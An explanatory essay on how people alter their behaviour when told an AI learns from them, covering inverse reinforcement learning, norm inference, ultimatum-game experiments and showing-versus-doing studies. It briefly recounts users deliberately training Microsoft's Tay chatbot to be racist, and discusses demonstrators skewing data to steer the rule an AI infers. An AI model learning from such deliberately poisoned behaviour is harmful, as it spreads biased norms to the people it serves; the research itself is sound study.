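# How people change their behaviour when an AI is learning from them, and what that does to the norms it infers

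## How does an AI infer a norm from what people do?

Learning from demonstration is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to behave from examples of what people do, instead of from goals or rules that a programmer has written. The person whose behaviour supplies the examples is the *demonstrator*, whether or not she knows it, and the AI system is the *learner*. Engineers use this method when good behaviour is easier to recognise than to specify. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) give the example of driving, where a driver balances several aims at once and it is hard to specify exactly how much of one she should give up for another.

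People often follow social and moral norms that they couldn't put into words. Most people know when they may interrupt a colleague, for example, but few could state the rule. An AI that works among people might therefore learn their norms by watching them. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) demonstrates this on a small scale in simulations. Its artificial agents learn norms by passive observation, and each treats the others' behaviour as evidence about rules it assumes they all share.

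People may act differently once they find out that an AI is learning from them. They may try to teach it, look good in front of it, or push it toward rules that suit them. To understand how this changes the norm the AI infers, we first need to know how the inference works when people are unaware that the AI is learning from them.

### Copying actions and inferring values

The simplest way to learn from a demonstrator is to copy her, which engineers call *behavioural cloning*. They record what she did in each situation and use these pairs as ordinary training data to fit a policy (a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation) that matches her choices as closely as possible. The method assumes that she chose well, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, so it copies her mistakes along with her skill.

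Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a numerical score for how good each situation or action is, and computes the policy that collects the most reward over time (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*). *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) does the reverse. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined the task as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

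An AI that infers people's values can adapt to new situations better than one that copies their habits. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the reward function is generally the most compact and transferable description of a task, because a learner that has it can compute new behaviour when the surroundings change.

Several sets of values can explain the same behaviour. A man who walks to work through the park may like the park, dislike the main road, or want a coffee from the kiosk at the far gate. Ramachandran and Amir describe a toy world in which the demonstrator keeps choosing an action that leads by chance to one of three states. Her behaviour would look the same whichever of the three she valued. They conclude that a learner should assign a probability to every candidate reward function instead of settling on one.

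How much it matters if an AI infers the wrong preferences depends on what the inference is for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. One is imitation, where the inferred preferences need not match the expert's as long as they help a robot imitate the expert better. The other is finding out what a person's goals are, which requires the inferred preferences to be accurate. Norm learning mostly falls under the second use, because a system that reproduces the movements of hospital staff but is wrong about what they think they owe their patients has not learned their norm.

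### How behaviour becomes evidence

To reason from actions back to values, a learner needs an assumption about how values produce actions in the first place. The usual one is that people choose better options more often, though not always. Researchers call it *Boltzmann rationality*, and write it like this:

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a,R))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\alpha\, Q(s,a',R))}$$

Here $R$ is a candidate reward function, $s$ the situation and $a$ the action. $Q(s,a,R)$ is the total reward the person can expect if she takes $a$ now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. The number $\alpha$ is how reliably she picks the better option. When $\alpha$ is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to never making a mistake.

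Bayes' rule then turns a record of actions into probabilities for reward functions:

$$P(R \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(R) \prod_i P(a_i \mid s_i, R)$$

The learner starts with a prior probability $P(R)$ for each candidate set of values $R$. For each action the demonstrator took, it multiplies that probability by the probability that a person with those values would have taken the same action. Candidates that made the observed actions more likely become more probable relative to the rest.

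Ramachandran and Amir state that multiplying in this way is valid only if the demonstrator is trying to maximise her total reward under $R$ and follows one fixed policy that does not change with time or with what has happened so far. Their model has no term for an observer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) point out in *Showing versus Doing* that work on IRL typically assumes demonstrators are only *doing* the task, not trying to *show* anyone how to do it. In their example, a cook who is alone prepares a chicken as efficiently as she safely can, but in front of a complete beginner she makes sure the beginner sees her wash her hands thoroughly after touching the raw meat.

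Skalse and Abate's analysis suggests that very mild errors in a learner's assumptions about how values produce behaviour can lead to very large errors in the values it infers. A demonstrator has true values $R^*$, which a process $g$ turns into behaviour. The learner assumes a different process, $f$, and infers values $R_h$ that would have produced the same behaviour under $f$, so that $f(R_h) = g(R^*)$. If $f$ and $g$ differ, $R_h$ and $R^*$ can differ too. This is a warning based on theorems about what can go wrong, and it does not measure how far off a learner would be on a given hospital ward or road.

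The learner also cannot simply work out the right $f$ from the same data. Skalse and Abate cite Armstrong and Mindermann's (2018) result that a learner guided only by a preference for simple explanations cannot recover both a person's values and the way she acts on them from a single set of observations. So if people behaved differently because they knew about the learner, the learner will generally need further information to discover this.

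### What people do and what they approve of

The word "norm" has two meanings, which Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) distinguished in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. A *descriptive norm* is what most people in a group do. An *injunctive norm* is what people in the group approve of and expect of one another. People confuse the two because they often coincide, but a learner can get one right and the other wrong.

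In a hospital parking garage with no bins, Cialdini and colleagues put a large handbill under the windscreen wiper of every car and watched from hiding what 139 returning drivers did with it. The researchers had swept the floor clean for some drivers and strewn it with cups, wrappers and cigarette ends for others. In the clean garage 11% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, and in the littered one 41% did. The two conditions gave drivers different evidence of what other people do there, but disapproval of littering was presumably much the same in both, since this was one garage over a few days and the rule against littering is widely and strongly held. FORRT's *Social Norms*, an open textbook chapter, describes a 2021 replication in which the state of the surroundings again influenced littering.

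A learner that observed only the littered garage could correctly record that littering is common there, but it would be wrong to conclude that people think littering is acceptable. Inferring a descriptive norm takes little more than counting how often people do something. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) therefore leaves descriptive norms out of its model and examines how people infer injunctive norms.

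Tan and Ong gave 200 American participants two short stories. In one, a customer finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves without returning the tray. After reading this, participants thought it less likely that the restaurant had a norm of returning trays. If another customer asked the first to take the tray back, they thought the norm more likely again. The second story, about dropping paper in the street, produced the same pattern. Tan and Ong could predict these judgments well with three Bayesian models in which an action has two possible causes, a personal desire and a norm that everyone present shares. Across the two stories, these models' predictions had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with participants' answers. A model with norms but no desires did far worse, with correlations of 0.38 and 0.46. The tray story gives weaker evidence for including norms, because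 a model with only desires had a correlation of 0.94. The littering story gives stronger evidence, because the correlation for that model was 0.77 and all three combined models did better.

Here people were reasoning about other people, but a machine could do the same calculation. Reproach reveals what Casey expects of others, which compliance does not. In both stories, the person who breaks the rule does not know that anyone is looking, so participants never had to ask whether the behaviour was for show.

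The two senses may not be wholly separate. Tan and Ong mention Cristina Bicchieri's philosophical account of social norms, in which a norm is a preference that depends on shared expectations about behaviour. If that is right, what a person sees others do can change how much she cares about the rule, so a learner that measures her commitment has measured it in only one setting.

### A nurse and a bottle of hand gel

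A hospital ward offers a case small enough to work out in full. The numbers are invented. A nurse moves from one patient to the next and either cleans her hands or does not. Let $w$ be the weight she gives to the norm that staff should clean their hands, and $c$ the cost in time, in the same units. Cleaning is then worth $w - c$ to her and skipping is worth zero. With $\alpha$ set to 1, the choice formula shrinks to

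$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w - c))}$$

A learner that knows $c$ and observes a compliance rate $p$ can solve this for the weight, $w = c + \ln(p/(1-p))$. If $c = 1$ and the nurse cleans her hands 50% of the time, the logarithm is zero and $w = 1$, so the norm matters exactly as much to her as the time it takes. With the same $c$, a rate of 73% implies $w = 2$, 88% implies $w = 3$, and 27% implies $w = 0$.

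A learner with only a few observations would use Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts with two equally likely candidates, $w = 1$ and $w = 3$, and then sees the nurse clean her hands on eight of ten occasions. That record is about five times as probable if $w = 3$ as if $w = 1$, so the probability that $w = 3$ rises from 50% to about 84%. If she had cleaned her hands on five of the ten occasions, it would have fallen to about 1%.

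The model also shows why IRL can be more useful than copying behaviour. Suppose the hospital puts a gel dispenser at every bed, and the cost drops from 1 to 0. A policy cloned from the nurse who complied half the time will still comply half the time, whereas a learner that has inferred $w = 1$ predicts that she will now clean her hands on 73% of occasions.

If every nurse on the ward is like her, the descriptive norm is that staff clean their hands about half the time. The injunctive norm may well be that they should do it every time, and all of them might agree with it. The weight $w$ measures how strongly the injunctive norm influences one person when she is short of time, so it differs from both norms. To infer what the ward approves of, a learner would also need evidence like Casey's, such as a colleague's complaint. The compliance rate fixes only the difference between $w$ and $c$. A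 rate of 50% fits a nurse with $w = 4$ and $c = 4$ just as well, so the learner must get $c$ from another source.

### What changes when the nurse knows

Now the hospital tells the nurse that an AI is learning from the ward. Her choice may then include another term, $m$, for the effect of knowing this, so that cleaning is worth $w - c + m$. If $w$, $c$ and $m$ are all 1, she cleans her hands 73% of the time. A learner whose model omits $m$ infers $w = 2$. From the record of compliance alone, it could not distinguish her from a more conscientious nurse who did not know anyone was watching. The error carries over to new situations. With gel at every bed and the AI gone, the learner predicts 88% compliance, but the true figure is 73%.

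*Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes *instrumental* actions, which are meant to produce a result in the world, such as clean hands, from *belief-directed* actions, which are meant to influence what an observer thinks. One movement can be both. The nurse could have at least three reasons to care what the learner thinks.

She may want to teach the rule, like the cook with the beginner, and so clean her hands at times when she would otherwise have hurried on. A learner that doesn't account for this sets $w$ too high, because it treats the extra effort she makes to teach the rule as effort she would make to follow it on an ordinary day.

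She may want to look good to the learner or to anyone who might read its records. A learner that doesn't account for this also sets $w$ too high, because it attributes compliance to the norm when that compliance came from having an audience.

Or she may want to influence the rule, since she will have to work under whatever standard the hospital derives from the data, and a lenient one would save her time. If the learner ignores this motive, its estimate of $w$ will be wrong in the direction she prefers, because she chose her actions to influence that estimate. If the hope of a lenient rule contributes $m = -1$, her compliance drops to 27%, and the learner infers that she gives the norm no weight.

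The same nurse can have more than one of these wishes. If vanity adds 1 and the hope of a lenient rule subtracts 1, she cleans her hands half the time, as she did before anyone told her. The learner then infers the right $w$ by luck.

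## Do people behave differently when told that an AI is learning from them?

In the hospital example, the nurse's behaviour changed by an invented amount, $m$, once she knew an AI was learning from her. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, have run experiments to test whether real people change too. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, Treiman got the idea from her own social media feed, where she deliberately swipes past some videos so the algorithm will show her fewer like them.

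### The ultimatum game

All of these experiments use the ultimatum game, a standard test of how much people care about fairness. Two people have a sum of money to divide, such as \$10. One, the proposer, suggests a split, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they divide the money that way, and if not, neither gets anything.

A responder who rejects an offer gets nothing, so one who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero. In practice, responders often reject offers of less than about 30% of the total, and one prominent theory is that unfair offers make them angry enough to give up money to punish the proposer. If an AI is learning how to make offers from the responder's choices, rejecting low offers could also be a way for her to teach it that they fail.

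### Giving up money to train an AI

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) reported two experiments in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. In the first, 213 people played the responder online for 24 rounds. The researchers presented half the offers as coming from an AI and half as coming from another participant. Offers ranged from \$1 to \$6 out of \$10, and the researchers counted offers of \$3 or less as unfair.

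The researchers told 110 of these people, chosen at random, that their choices would train an AI they would play against in a later session. In every round, this group saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 played the same game but were told nothing about training.

The people training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the other group did, but the two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. If training made no difference, a gap in rejections at least this large would turn up by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. The reported test statistics imply that the gap was modest, at roughly a third of a standard deviation, which is a measure of how much people within a group differ.

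These participants expected to meet the AI again, in a session with a bigger bonus, so they may have been training it to make them better offers. The second experiment tested this with three groups. The researchers told 127 people that they would meet the AI they had trained, told 107 that only other participants would meet it, and told a control group of 101 nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, by around two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is nearly twice the gap in the first experiment. Treiman and colleagues found no statistical difference between people training the AI for themselves and people training it for strangers. There could still be a small difference, but self-interest can't have been the main reason for the extra rejections.

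In this second experiment, the training groups also accepted fewer of the offers the researchers had classed as fair. Nearly all of this drop came from offers of \$4, the lowest in that class. The first experiment showed no such drop at \$4, so this finding is less certain than the change for unfair offers.

Whether an offer supposedly came from a person or an AI made no detectable difference in either experiment. This was surprising because most earlier studies had found that people accept unfair offers more readily from a computer. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their human proposers, whom participants saw only as an outline of a head, were too anonymous to make anyone angry. The kind of proposer may still matter in other settings. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), a study of 2,658 people, participants judged it more appropriate to reject an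 offer from a machine than the same offer from a human. But the kind of proposer can't explain the effect of training in Treiman and colleagues' experiments, since every group received the same mix of human and AI offers.

### What an AI would learn from each group

Suppose an AI learns from these choices in the way the last section described. Let $k$ be the offer that a responder is equally likely to accept or reject, and let accepting an offer of $x$ dollars be worth $x - k$ to her. With $\alpha$ set to 2, the choice formula gives

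$$P(\text{accept } x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-2(x - k))}$$

The following numbers are invented. Uninformed responders have $k = 2.5$. Responders who know that they are training an AI are a little more inclined to reject offers, which adds $m = 1$ and raises the offer they are equally likely to accept or reject to \$3.50. The table shows how often each group accepts an offer, and how much of \$10 an AI proposer would keep on average.

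| Offer | Uninformed: accept | AI keeps | Informed: accept | AI keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$2 | 27% | \$2.15 | 5% | \$0.38 |
| \$3 | 73% | \$5.12 | 27% | \$1.88 |
| \$4 | 95% | \$5.72 | 73% | \$4.39 |
| \$5 | 99% | \$4.97 | 95% | \$4.76 |

An AI that tries to keep as much money as possible will offer \$4 if it learned from the uninformed group and \$5 if it learned from the informed one. If it learned from the informed group and its model has no term for $m$, it will treat \$3.50 as the ordinary standard. It will then offer \$5 to people who are not training anything and keep \$4.97 on average, although it would have kept \$5.72 on average by offering \$4.

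Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the AI is for. Treiman gave GovTech an example where it would. People who know they are training a self-driving car might drive especially carefully, and the car would learn to do the same. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that drove perfectly might be more dangerous than one that drove like everybody else. A car has to predict other drivers, so it needs to learn the descriptive norm.

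The informed group might be the better guide to the injunctive norm for an AI that divides money. Someone who accepts \$3 because she wants the money may still think the offer is unfair, and knowing she is training an AI may lead her to reject it for that reason. The acceptance rates can't confirm this, because they don't measure whether people thought an offer was fair.

The calculation also assumes that the AI tries to keep money for itself. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn, and they point out that it could have had other aims, such as making fair offers or minimising what participants earn. An AI trying to minimise participants' earnings would learn from rejections to make more low offers, because responders who reject them get nothing. Participants therefore had to guess what their rejections would teach the AI. Treiman and colleagues expect that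 people who knew the AI's aim would adapt to it, for instance by rejecting even more offers if it aimed to maximise its own reward.

### Are people really trying to teach?

The extra rejections look like teaching, but the 2023 experiments allow other explanations, including the picture of a webcam that only the training groups saw. People sometimes behave better when they feel watched. The researchers recorded everyone's choices, so all the participants were observed in some sense, but the picture may have made the training groups more conscious of it.

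*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five studies and again found that people changed their behaviour to train an AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit from it. GovTech reports that the team also removed the webcam icon and participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the icon did not cause the whole effect. But these participants still knew that an AI was learning from them, and some may have wanted to look fair to it or to the researchers. Changing the screen cannot rule this out, because people who know that an AI is learning from them also know that something is observing them.

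Another worry is that rejecting unfair offers cost participants very little. In the 2023 experiments, the bonus was 5% of what the participant had earned in one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a \$3 offer therefore cost at most 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. If each amount came up equally often, a participant who rejected every unfair offer gave up about 5 cents on average compared with one who accepted them all. Basic pay for the six-minute session was about 85 cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is at stake, and they suggest raising the stakes to see whether people at some point stop giving up money to train a fair AI.

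Another problem with the second 2023 experiment is that the strangers who would meet the AI were going to be responders, like the participants themselves. A rejection would therefore both promote fairness and get more money for people in the participant's own position. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role by having participants train an AI responder, which would later react to proposals from them or from other participants.

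Teaching the AI to be fair therefore costs participants money. If a participant accepts an offer of \$2, she gets the \$2 and teaches the AI to accept low offers, so she can keep most of the money when she becomes the proposer. If she rejects it, she gives up the \$2 and may also earn less later. Participants in all three experiments still rejected unfair offers.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI lean towards intuition instead of deliberation. This fits the earlier finding in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* that, in the ordinary game, people who are more inclined to question their first response accept more unfair offers. But a person can think hard about an offer and still reject it. She may believe that an AI responder ought to reject unfair offers, and decide that teaching it to do so is worth the money she gives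 up. The 2025 result shows that participants weren't maximising their earnings, but not how much they thought about their choices.

Kool has given two different explanations. In an article by TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the research, he said participants in the first 2023 experiment thought about the consequences and realised that a small loss now could pay off in the next session. He was more doubtful in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a WashU press release about the 2024 paper. He said there that participants might not be thinking about future consequences, and that the experiment might simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

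The TRIADS article supports his doubt. It mentions a version of the experiment in which the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI they trained, and the results were much the same. This can't be explained by a wish to help later participants, or by a hope that strangers would return the favour by training a fair AI, a possible motive suggested in the 2023 paper. Perhaps participants assumed that somebody would use the AI elsewhere, or perhaps the mere mention of training made them think about how people ought to behave, and they then behaved that way.

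A learner that leaves out $m$ will overestimate $k$ whatever the reason, but the reason matters for predicting $m$ in a new setting. Someone who rejects in order to teach the AI should reject less if she learns that it ignores rejections, whereas someone whose sense of fairness has been heightened would keep rejecting as often.

All of this evidence comes from one team and one game, in which most people roughly agree on what is fair. Treiman and colleagues say they can't generalise beyond similar situations. They contrast the game with kidney allocation, where people disagree about how much weight to give to a patient's age, waiting time and urgency of need. People training an AI to allocate kidneys might all change their behaviour but teach it different norms. Some people also don't want an AI to behave well. When Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations,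 users deliberately trained it to be racist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### After the training ends

In the nurse example, the AI's effect ends as soon as the AI is gone. The 2024 studies suggest that real people may not return to their old behaviour so quickly. Treiman and colleagues invited participants to play again, telling them that their choices would not train an AI this time. GovTech reports that the sessions were two or three days apart. People who had trained an AI in the first session, which took only about five minutes, continued to reject more unfair offers in the second. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit.

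The evidence that the change persists is weaker than the evidence for the basic effect. *Game theory as a way to control AI*, Kuznetsova's translation of a news article about the studies, reports that the change persisted in two of the three experiments that included a second session. The results of the team's pre-planned analyses also sometimes differed across experiments. The article gives two possible reasons: the experiments may have had too few participants to detect small effects reliably, and a few of the many tests may have come out positive by chance. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU.

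Habit is also only one possible reason for people to carry on. Some may have wanted to be consistent with what they had done two days earlier. Others may have decided, after thinking about it, that \$3 out of \$10 was too little. In that case, training the AI changed their standard of fairness, and a learner that observed them afterwards would be right to infer a higher $k$.

If the change persists, $m$ is harder to measure. A hospital might try to measure how much its announcement affected the nurses by switching off the AI, telling everyone, and recording hand-cleaning for another week. If the nurses kept up their new behaviour, the two records would match and the hospital would wrongly conclude that $m$ was zero. It would be better to take the baseline before the announcement, or from a similar ward where nobody had heard about the AI.

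### People who agree without reading

In these experiments, the researchers made sure participants knew about the training, but most people who supply data to an AI find out, if at all, from a notice they can click past. Privacy regulations increasingly require organisations to disclose AI training and ask for consent. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested how such requests affect the data.

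Asking people for consent to train an AI on their choices could change the behaviour the AI learns from in three ways. The people who agree may differ from those who refuse. People may behave differently because they know that training is taking place. Or they may change their behaviour only if they read about how the AI will use their choices.

Participants again played the responder in the ultimatum game. In the first experiment, the researchers varied whether people could opt into AI training and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers.

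The second experiment compared brief disclosures with detailed ones. Reading times and changes in behaviour were similar for both. Detail may still matter, because people who spend no longer on a longer text have probably not taken in much more of it.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that telling people about AI training changes the data only when they engage with the information. But participants chose whether to read it, and those who cared enough about fairness to open a page on AI training might have rejected more unfair offers even if they hadn't read it.

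An invented example shows how far the results can separate these two explanations. Suppose people who know nothing about the training reject 50% of unfair offers on average. Among people offered the information, a quarter read it, and they reject 70%. If reading caused the whole difference, the people who skipped the text should still reject 50%. If the difference comes entirely from who chose to read, the readers would have rejected 70% anyway, so the others must reject about 43% for the overall average to be 50%.

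In the actual experiment, people who opted in without reading behaved similarly to people who were unaware of the training. This is evidence that reading had an effect, but it isn't decisive, because the two predictions get closer as fewer people read. If only one person in ten had read the text, choice alone would put the non-readers at about 48%, which is hard to distinguish from 50%. Knowing about the training might also have raised the non-readers from 43% to 50%, hiding a difference between people who choose to read and people who don't.

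A better comparison is between everyone who had the option of reading, whether or not they used it, and everyone who did not have it. Chance alone decides who is in which group, so the groups should contain equal shares of fair-minded people. In the invented example, the group with the option would reject 55% of unfair offers if reading has an effect and 50% if it has none. Researchers could also require some people, chosen at random, to read the text.

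The 2023 experiments already come close to that. Participants could not choose whether to learn about the training. Those randomly assigned to see a label reminding them of it on every round rejected more unfair offers than those who did not see it. Information about AI training can therefore change behaviour even without self-selection. The 2026 experiments show that a notice may not change behaviour when people can skip it.

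Some people may respond by supplying no data. Esade's *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on* describes research by Alexander Staub and colleagues on whether people become less willing to share their work online when it may train an AI. The findings raise questions about the future supply of diverse, high-quality data. A learner can't correct for these people by modelling their choices, because it has no data on those choices.

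The users who remain are a mix of people who have read the notice and people who haven't, and the AI learns from both. Suppose a service's users behave like the invented responders in the table, and that the quarter who have read the notice have $k = 3.5$, while the rest have $k = 2.5$. Together they accept 62% of \$3 offers and 90% of \$4 offers. A learner that assumes they are all alike would infer a $k$ of about \$2.76 from the first figure and \$2.92 from the second, but nobody in the data has either standard. If the service records who opened the notice, it can estimate the two groups separately, though the difference between them will still partly reflect whatever made some users curious enough to open it.

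## How does showing a task differ from doing it?

Treiman and colleagues told people that an AI was learning from them but didn't ask anyone to teach it, so it is hard to say whether the extra rejections were meant to teach it. Other researchers have studied teaching more directly by asking some people to do a task and others to show somebody how to do it, then comparing how the two groups behaved.

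### Choosing examples to teach with

This work builds on research into how people teach concepts by example. Ho and colleagues illustrate the idea with even numbers. Someone who picks three even numbers at random from a list, with repeats allowed, is as likely to get 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202. A teacher would choose the second set, because a learner who hears 2, 2 and 2 will probably think the concept is "the number 2".

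Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned this into a mathematical model. Most earlier theories had assumed that a learner's examples are generated more or less at random. In the new model, a teacher picks the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right concept, which tend to be those that rule out the alternatives. A learner who knows this can draw stronger conclusions from the same examples. They tested the model with "teaching games", in which participants acted as teachers, choosing examples, and as learners, interpreting them. The model fitted people's choices well for all three kinds of concept tested: rules, categories built around a typical case, and causal structures.

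### From doing to showing in three steps

In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues applied this idea to actions. They start with a doer, who follows the Boltzmann formula from the first section, with $1/\lambda$ in place of its $\alpha$. Multiplying the probabilities of her actions gives $P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)$, the probability that a doer with reward function $R$ takes a whole route $j$. An observer who sees the route, and thinks she is only doing the task, applies Bayes' rule as before:

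$$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

A shower knows the true $R$ and prefers routes that would lead this observer to believe in it:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

When the teacher's exponent $\alpha$ is zero, she picks a route at random. As $\alpha$ grows, she comes closer to always picking the most informative one.

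In an invented example, a player can go straight to a goal or make a detour over an orange tile, which is either safe or dangerous. A doer makes the detour 30% of the time if the tile is safe and 5% of the time if it is dangerous. The observer starts out thinking the tile is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. If he sees the doer make the detour, the probability that the tile is safe rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. If he sees the doer go straight, it falls to 0.70/(0.70 + 0.95), or 42%.

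Suppose the tile is safe, and the player wants to show this with $\alpha = 4$. A detour would leave the observer about twice as confident in the truth as the direct route would (86% against 42%). Raising that ratio to the fourth power makes the player about 17 times as likely to detour as to go straight, so she detours 94% of the time. If the tile is dangerous, going straight leaves the observer four times as confident in the truth (58% against 14%), and the player detours only 0.4% of the time. When she is just doing the task, she detours 30% of the time if the tile is safe and 5% if it is dangerous, so showing exaggerates a difference that was already there.

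Showing the task helps the observer much more when the tile is safe. After one round of watching someone simply do the task, he would assign the truth an average probability of 55%. If he watches someone show it, the average is 83% when the tile is safe but only 57% when it is dangerous. People doing the task nearly always avoid a dangerous tile anyway, so someone showing it can add very little by avoiding the tile too.

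The observer in this example is a *literal learner*, which treats all behaviour as doing the task. A *pedagogic learner* treats behaviour as showing the task, so it applies Bayes' rule to the percentages for a player who is showing instead of those for a player who is doing. It would be 99.6% sure that the tile is safe after a detour, and 95% sure that the tile is dangerous after a direct route. These stronger conclusions are justified only if the player is teaching.

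One weakness of the 2016 formula is that it has no term for what a route costs the teacher. With $\alpha = 1$, she would walk over a dangerous tile 20% of the time, four times as often as a doer, even though this costs her points and misleads the observer. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, solved this by giving the shower a reward with two parts:

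$$R_{\text{show}} = R + \kappa\,(b' - b)$$

$R$ is now the number of points she earns from an action, $b$ and $b'$ are the observer's belief in the truth before and after it, and $\kappa$ is how much she cares about informing him. A teacher with a small $\kappa$ will choose a more informative action only if she loses few points by doing so.

### What people did when asked to show

Ho and colleagues tested the 2016 model in two online experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. Those doing the task earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while those showing it earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

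For two of the goals, some routes were more distinctive than others. For example, a player could reach one of them by going right and then up, but someone heading for a different goal would also go right first. People showing the task took the distinctive route about 1.8 times out of three, compared with about once for people just doing it. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but people showing the task swerved more on the way there. Ho and colleagues suggest that these players were trying to signal that they were heading straight for the goal, which on a square grid meant moving in a zigzag.

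A reviewer of the draft by Ho and colleagues pointed out that the purpose of the distinctive routes isn't obvious. A player already reveals where a goal is by entering it. People may signal out of habit even when the signal adds nothing, or they may want the observer to understand as early as possible.

The second experiment gave the people showing the task more to teach. Each of three tile colours could be either safe or dangerous, which made eight combinations, and anyone who stepped on a dangerous tile lost two points. The researchers told everyone which colours were safe. They also told those showing the task that another person would watch them, without seeing their points, and then use what they had learned on a different grid. The change of grid matters because, as *Communication in Action* explains, someone who only has to teach a single route can walk it and let the learner copy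 them. Showing becomes different from doing when the learner has to apply the lesson elsewhere, as is always the case with a norm.

Doers took efficient routes to the goal. Showers wandered over several safe colours, and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which everyone knew were safe. After first stepping on a coloured tile, showers spent 87% of their moves on coloured tiles and doers 82%. The clearest difference was in looping back and forth. Ho and colleagues counted an average of 1.38 returns to an earlier position among showers and 0.10 among doers. (The test statistic they print for this comparison is about half what their averages and standard errors imply, but the difference is clear either way.)

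The model of showing explained the showers' behaviour better than the model of doing, even when Ho and colleagues let the model of doing be as random as it needed to be. This suggests that the showers weren't just acting more randomly, which would also have made their routes longer and more varied. The 2018 paper reanalysed the same data with the two-part reward. Adding the wish to inform improved the fit significantly for showers in seven of the eight colour combinations, but for doers in only one.

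Participants in this experiment also gave up almost nothing by showing the task. They lost no points for extra steps on safe tiles, and those showing the task won about as much as those just doing it. We can therefore learn little from the results about how much people would give up to teach.

*Communication in Action* reports a second study, in which 80 new participants lost one point for each step and ten for landing on a red tile. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile. Strong jumpers did this three times in four, and weak ones one time in four. Participants who were showing the task had to convey whether the jumpers were strong or weak, and gained or lost 50 points depending on whether a partner got it right. They jumped more often than participants who were only doing the task, and a larger share of their jumps risked landing on red.

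The risky jumps are good evidence that people plan around what an observer will infer. A shower who only wanted her partner to see how often jumps worked could have jumped where there was no red tile. By trying to jump over a red one, she shows that she expects to clear it, and the observer can learn this even if she fails. Ho and colleagues also simulated a shower who thinks her observer can't reason about intentions. She made more jumps than a doer but did not take the extra risks.

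### Training an algorithm on the demonstrations

All of these showers thought they were teaching a person. To test whether showing also helps a machine, Ho and colleagues gave the demonstrations from the tile experiment to a standard algorithm, maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. It is a literal learner, because it searches for the tile values that would make the observed moves most probable if the player were only doing the task. The values it inferred from showers were still closer to the true ones overall than those it inferred from doers.

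This result is encouraging for training an AI on people who know it is learning from them, but the researchers made the problem easier by not letting the algorithm give any tile except the goal a value above zero. That restriction was correct in this game because no other tile earned points, but an AI learning from people in a hospital would not know in advance which actions they value for their own sake.

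Without the restriction, the algorithm might have concluded that showers liked the coloured tiles. The error could have been large for the orange tile. With $\lambda = 1$, a doer who makes the detour 30% of the time must value it 0.85 points less than the direct route, presumably because it is longer. If a literal learner sees a shower make the detour 94% of the time, it will infer that the detour is worth 2.8 points more than the direct route. To account for the difference, it must give the tile itself a value of about 3.7 points, when the true value is zero. An agent that planned with such values might pace back and forth on orange tiles instead of finishing the round. The researchers' restriction prevented this error by capping the algorithm's estimate at zero.

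The restriction does not protect against errors in the other direction. If the tile is dangerous, the 5% for someone doing the task implies a penalty of 2.1 points, whereas the 0.4% for someone showing it implies 4.7. A literal learner who was shown the task would then think the tile more than twice as bad as it is. Ho and colleagues found that the average distance between inferred and true values was smaller for showing than for doing, but a learner can be closer on average and still make this kind of error about particular tiles.

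### How people read a demonstration

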